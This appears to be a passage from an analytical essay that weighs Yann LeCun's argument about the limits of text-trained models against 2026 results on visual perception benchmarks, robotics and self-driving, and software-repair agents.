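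### Poor sight in models that can see

Those mistakes are common, and many involve things that small children find easy. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) contains 388 questions that require almost no language, such as following one line through a tangle or finding the shape that differs from the rest. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) has tasks that require scanning a whole picture, such as counting its separate regions. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) has questions about what a picture or video implies but doesn't show, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones, or why someone stops running after a bus.

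| Test | Date | Best model tested | Its score | People's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BabyVision* | January 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 49.7% | 94.1% |
| *An Exam for Active Observers* | July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 10.6% | 96.1% |
| *Humanity's Sixth Sense* | October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 53.6% | 93.1% |

In a pilot study, Gemini scored about 20 percentage points below six-year-olds on Chen and colleagues' questions. When it had to follow lines from one end to the other, it was right 13 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for adults. Yet the same model family had scored 93 percent on a test of college-level questions with pictures.

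Guo and colleagues also sorted 8,573 failed answers by cause. In 53 percent, the model had misread something visible, such as the size of an object or the direction it faced. In another 41 percent, it had failed to infer something out of sight, such as an earlier event or a person's motive. Faulty reasoning from correct information accounted for only 5 percent. Letting the models reason for longer helped modestly.

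Questions about social situations, rather than physics, were the hardest kind for 21 of the 25 models, with an average score of 24 percent, compared with 34 percent for the other kinds. LeCun's argument is mainly about objects and gravity, so it gives no particular reason to expect this.

Scores are also rising. Three successive versions of OpenAI's Sol model scored 30, 31 and 47 percent on the same questions. The latest score is still about half the human score, but the results show no sign of a fixed limit.

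The best models now make few mistakes on simpler questions. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 percent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of the questions. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers. More reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text, perhaps because reasoning can't recover a detail that the model missed in the image.

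The 73 percent is a share of the mistakes, so a model that gets 3 percent of answers wrong could have the same share and make only about two visual mistakes in a hundred answers. The share also depends on how many questions include pictures. The researchers started from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, so the test is not a fair sample of everything people find easy.

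A model that miscounts steaming mugs may still know that hot coffee steams. Only 16 of the 544 questions are in the category for everyday physical reasoning, which includes topics such as gravity and hidden objects. The visual mistakes therefore provide little evidence about whether a model understands cause and effect, the ability LeCun says is missing.

They do support his broader complaint about models that turn images into tokens and mix them with text. They fit less well with the argument from a child's data, because these models have already trained on huge numbers of images and still see worse than a six-year-old. More or better visual data might fix that, but so might a better way of learning from the data they have.

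### Robots and cars as evidence

In Seoul in October 2026, LeCun pointed to physical tasks instead. He said that no robot can do what a ten-year-old can do without training, and that "fully autonomous level five self-driving cars" don't exist, though a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*). Level five, the top of the industry's scale, means that a car can drive itself anywhere a person could.

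The contrast with a teenager is real, but it is weak evidence about text. Companies train self-driving cars largely on recordings from cameras and other sensors, and robots learn from video and recorded movements. These systems have had plenty of the sensory data that LeCun considers essential, yet they still need far more practice than a person. Their slow progress suggests that machines learn inefficiently from sensory data as well as from text, which supports LeCun's call for a new learning method more than it supports his prediction about text-only models.

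A more direct test would be to connect a good text-only model to a robot's camera and motors and measure how much practice it needed. If its training on text greatly shortened the practice, it must have learned something useful about the physical world. LeCun's account of what language models are missing would look much stronger if a robot using his company's world models learned to clear a table after a few hours of practice, while systems built on language models needed years of recordings.

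### What LeCun now concedes

LeCun accepted in Seoul that AI can prove mathematical theorems and pass professional exams (Jo, 2026, *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world*). He said that language models capture the knowledge in text, images and video well but don't reliably understand cause and effect in the physical world. The Korean news site inews24 reported that he said at the same event that today's AI only replays knowledge people have accumulated, except in mathematics and software development.

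Taken literally, the prediction is consistent with these concessions, because a system that proves theorems but can't load a dishwasher doesn't match people in every domain. But LeCun listed mathematics among the weaknesses of language models in 2024, and about two years later he counts it among their strengths. Anyone who relied on his warnings to predict what text-trained models could do would have been badly wrong about mathematics.

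According to Nam, he explains the exception by saying that language models excel at predictable sequences, such as code and mathematics, while the real world is much less predictable. This doesn't fit new proofs very well, since the proof of a famous open problem is hardly predictable when generations of mathematicians have failed to find it. Automatic checking is a more convincing explanation, because a model can try thousands of approaches and learn from the ones that work. If that is right, the important difference between tasks is whether their results can be checked. Some physical tasks do have checkable results, since a good simulator can check whether a planned movement would knock over a tower of blocks.

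LeCun also argued in Seoul that a system acting in "the real world or the digital world" must be able to predict the consequences of its actions. Fixing software faults tests this claim in the digital world. DeepSeek's model does this by running commands and editing files, for up to 500 steps, and it fixed 80.6 percent of the faults in the standard test. Either the model predicts the effects of its commands well enough, or it can do the job without predicting them. Both possibilities count against this part of LeCun's argument, at least for digital work.

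The concessions narrow the claim to a more plausible one, that training on text alone won't give a machine everyday physical competence. No evidence from 2026 contradicts this. But it covers only one part of human ability, and it no longer supports the suggestion that text-trained systems will remain shallow in everything else. Excluding mathematics and software also excludes much of the work AI companies are trying to automate, including a good deal of AI research.

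### Why developers add images and video

One could take the spread of multimodal models as agreement with LeCun. On this reading, developers began with text, ran into its limits and added the kind of data he had recommended, so his prediction about text-only models looks untested.

Adding images to language models can also be read as an ordinary extension of the method used for text. A developer can cut a picture into patches, turn the patches into tokens and feed them to the same kind of network that processes text. Developers would have good commercial reasons to do this even if text could teach a model everything about falling cups, because customers want to ask about photographs, charts and screenshots. Pictures and video also provide more training data as new text becomes scarce.

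LeCun rejects much of the first reading because, according to The Next Web, his criticism also covers models that combine images with text. By his account, the industry has not taken his advice, and its use of images does not mean it accepts his theory.

On the first reading, text lacks something important about the physical world, so adding images to a text-only model should make it much better at written questions about physical situations. On the second, images are mainly a convenience, so the model should gain the ability to discuss pictures and little else. In the closest comparison so far, Yang and Wang's team found a gain of only 2.3 percentage points on written questions about the senses and the body. That favours the second reading, though the models dated from 2024 and had learned mostly from still images.
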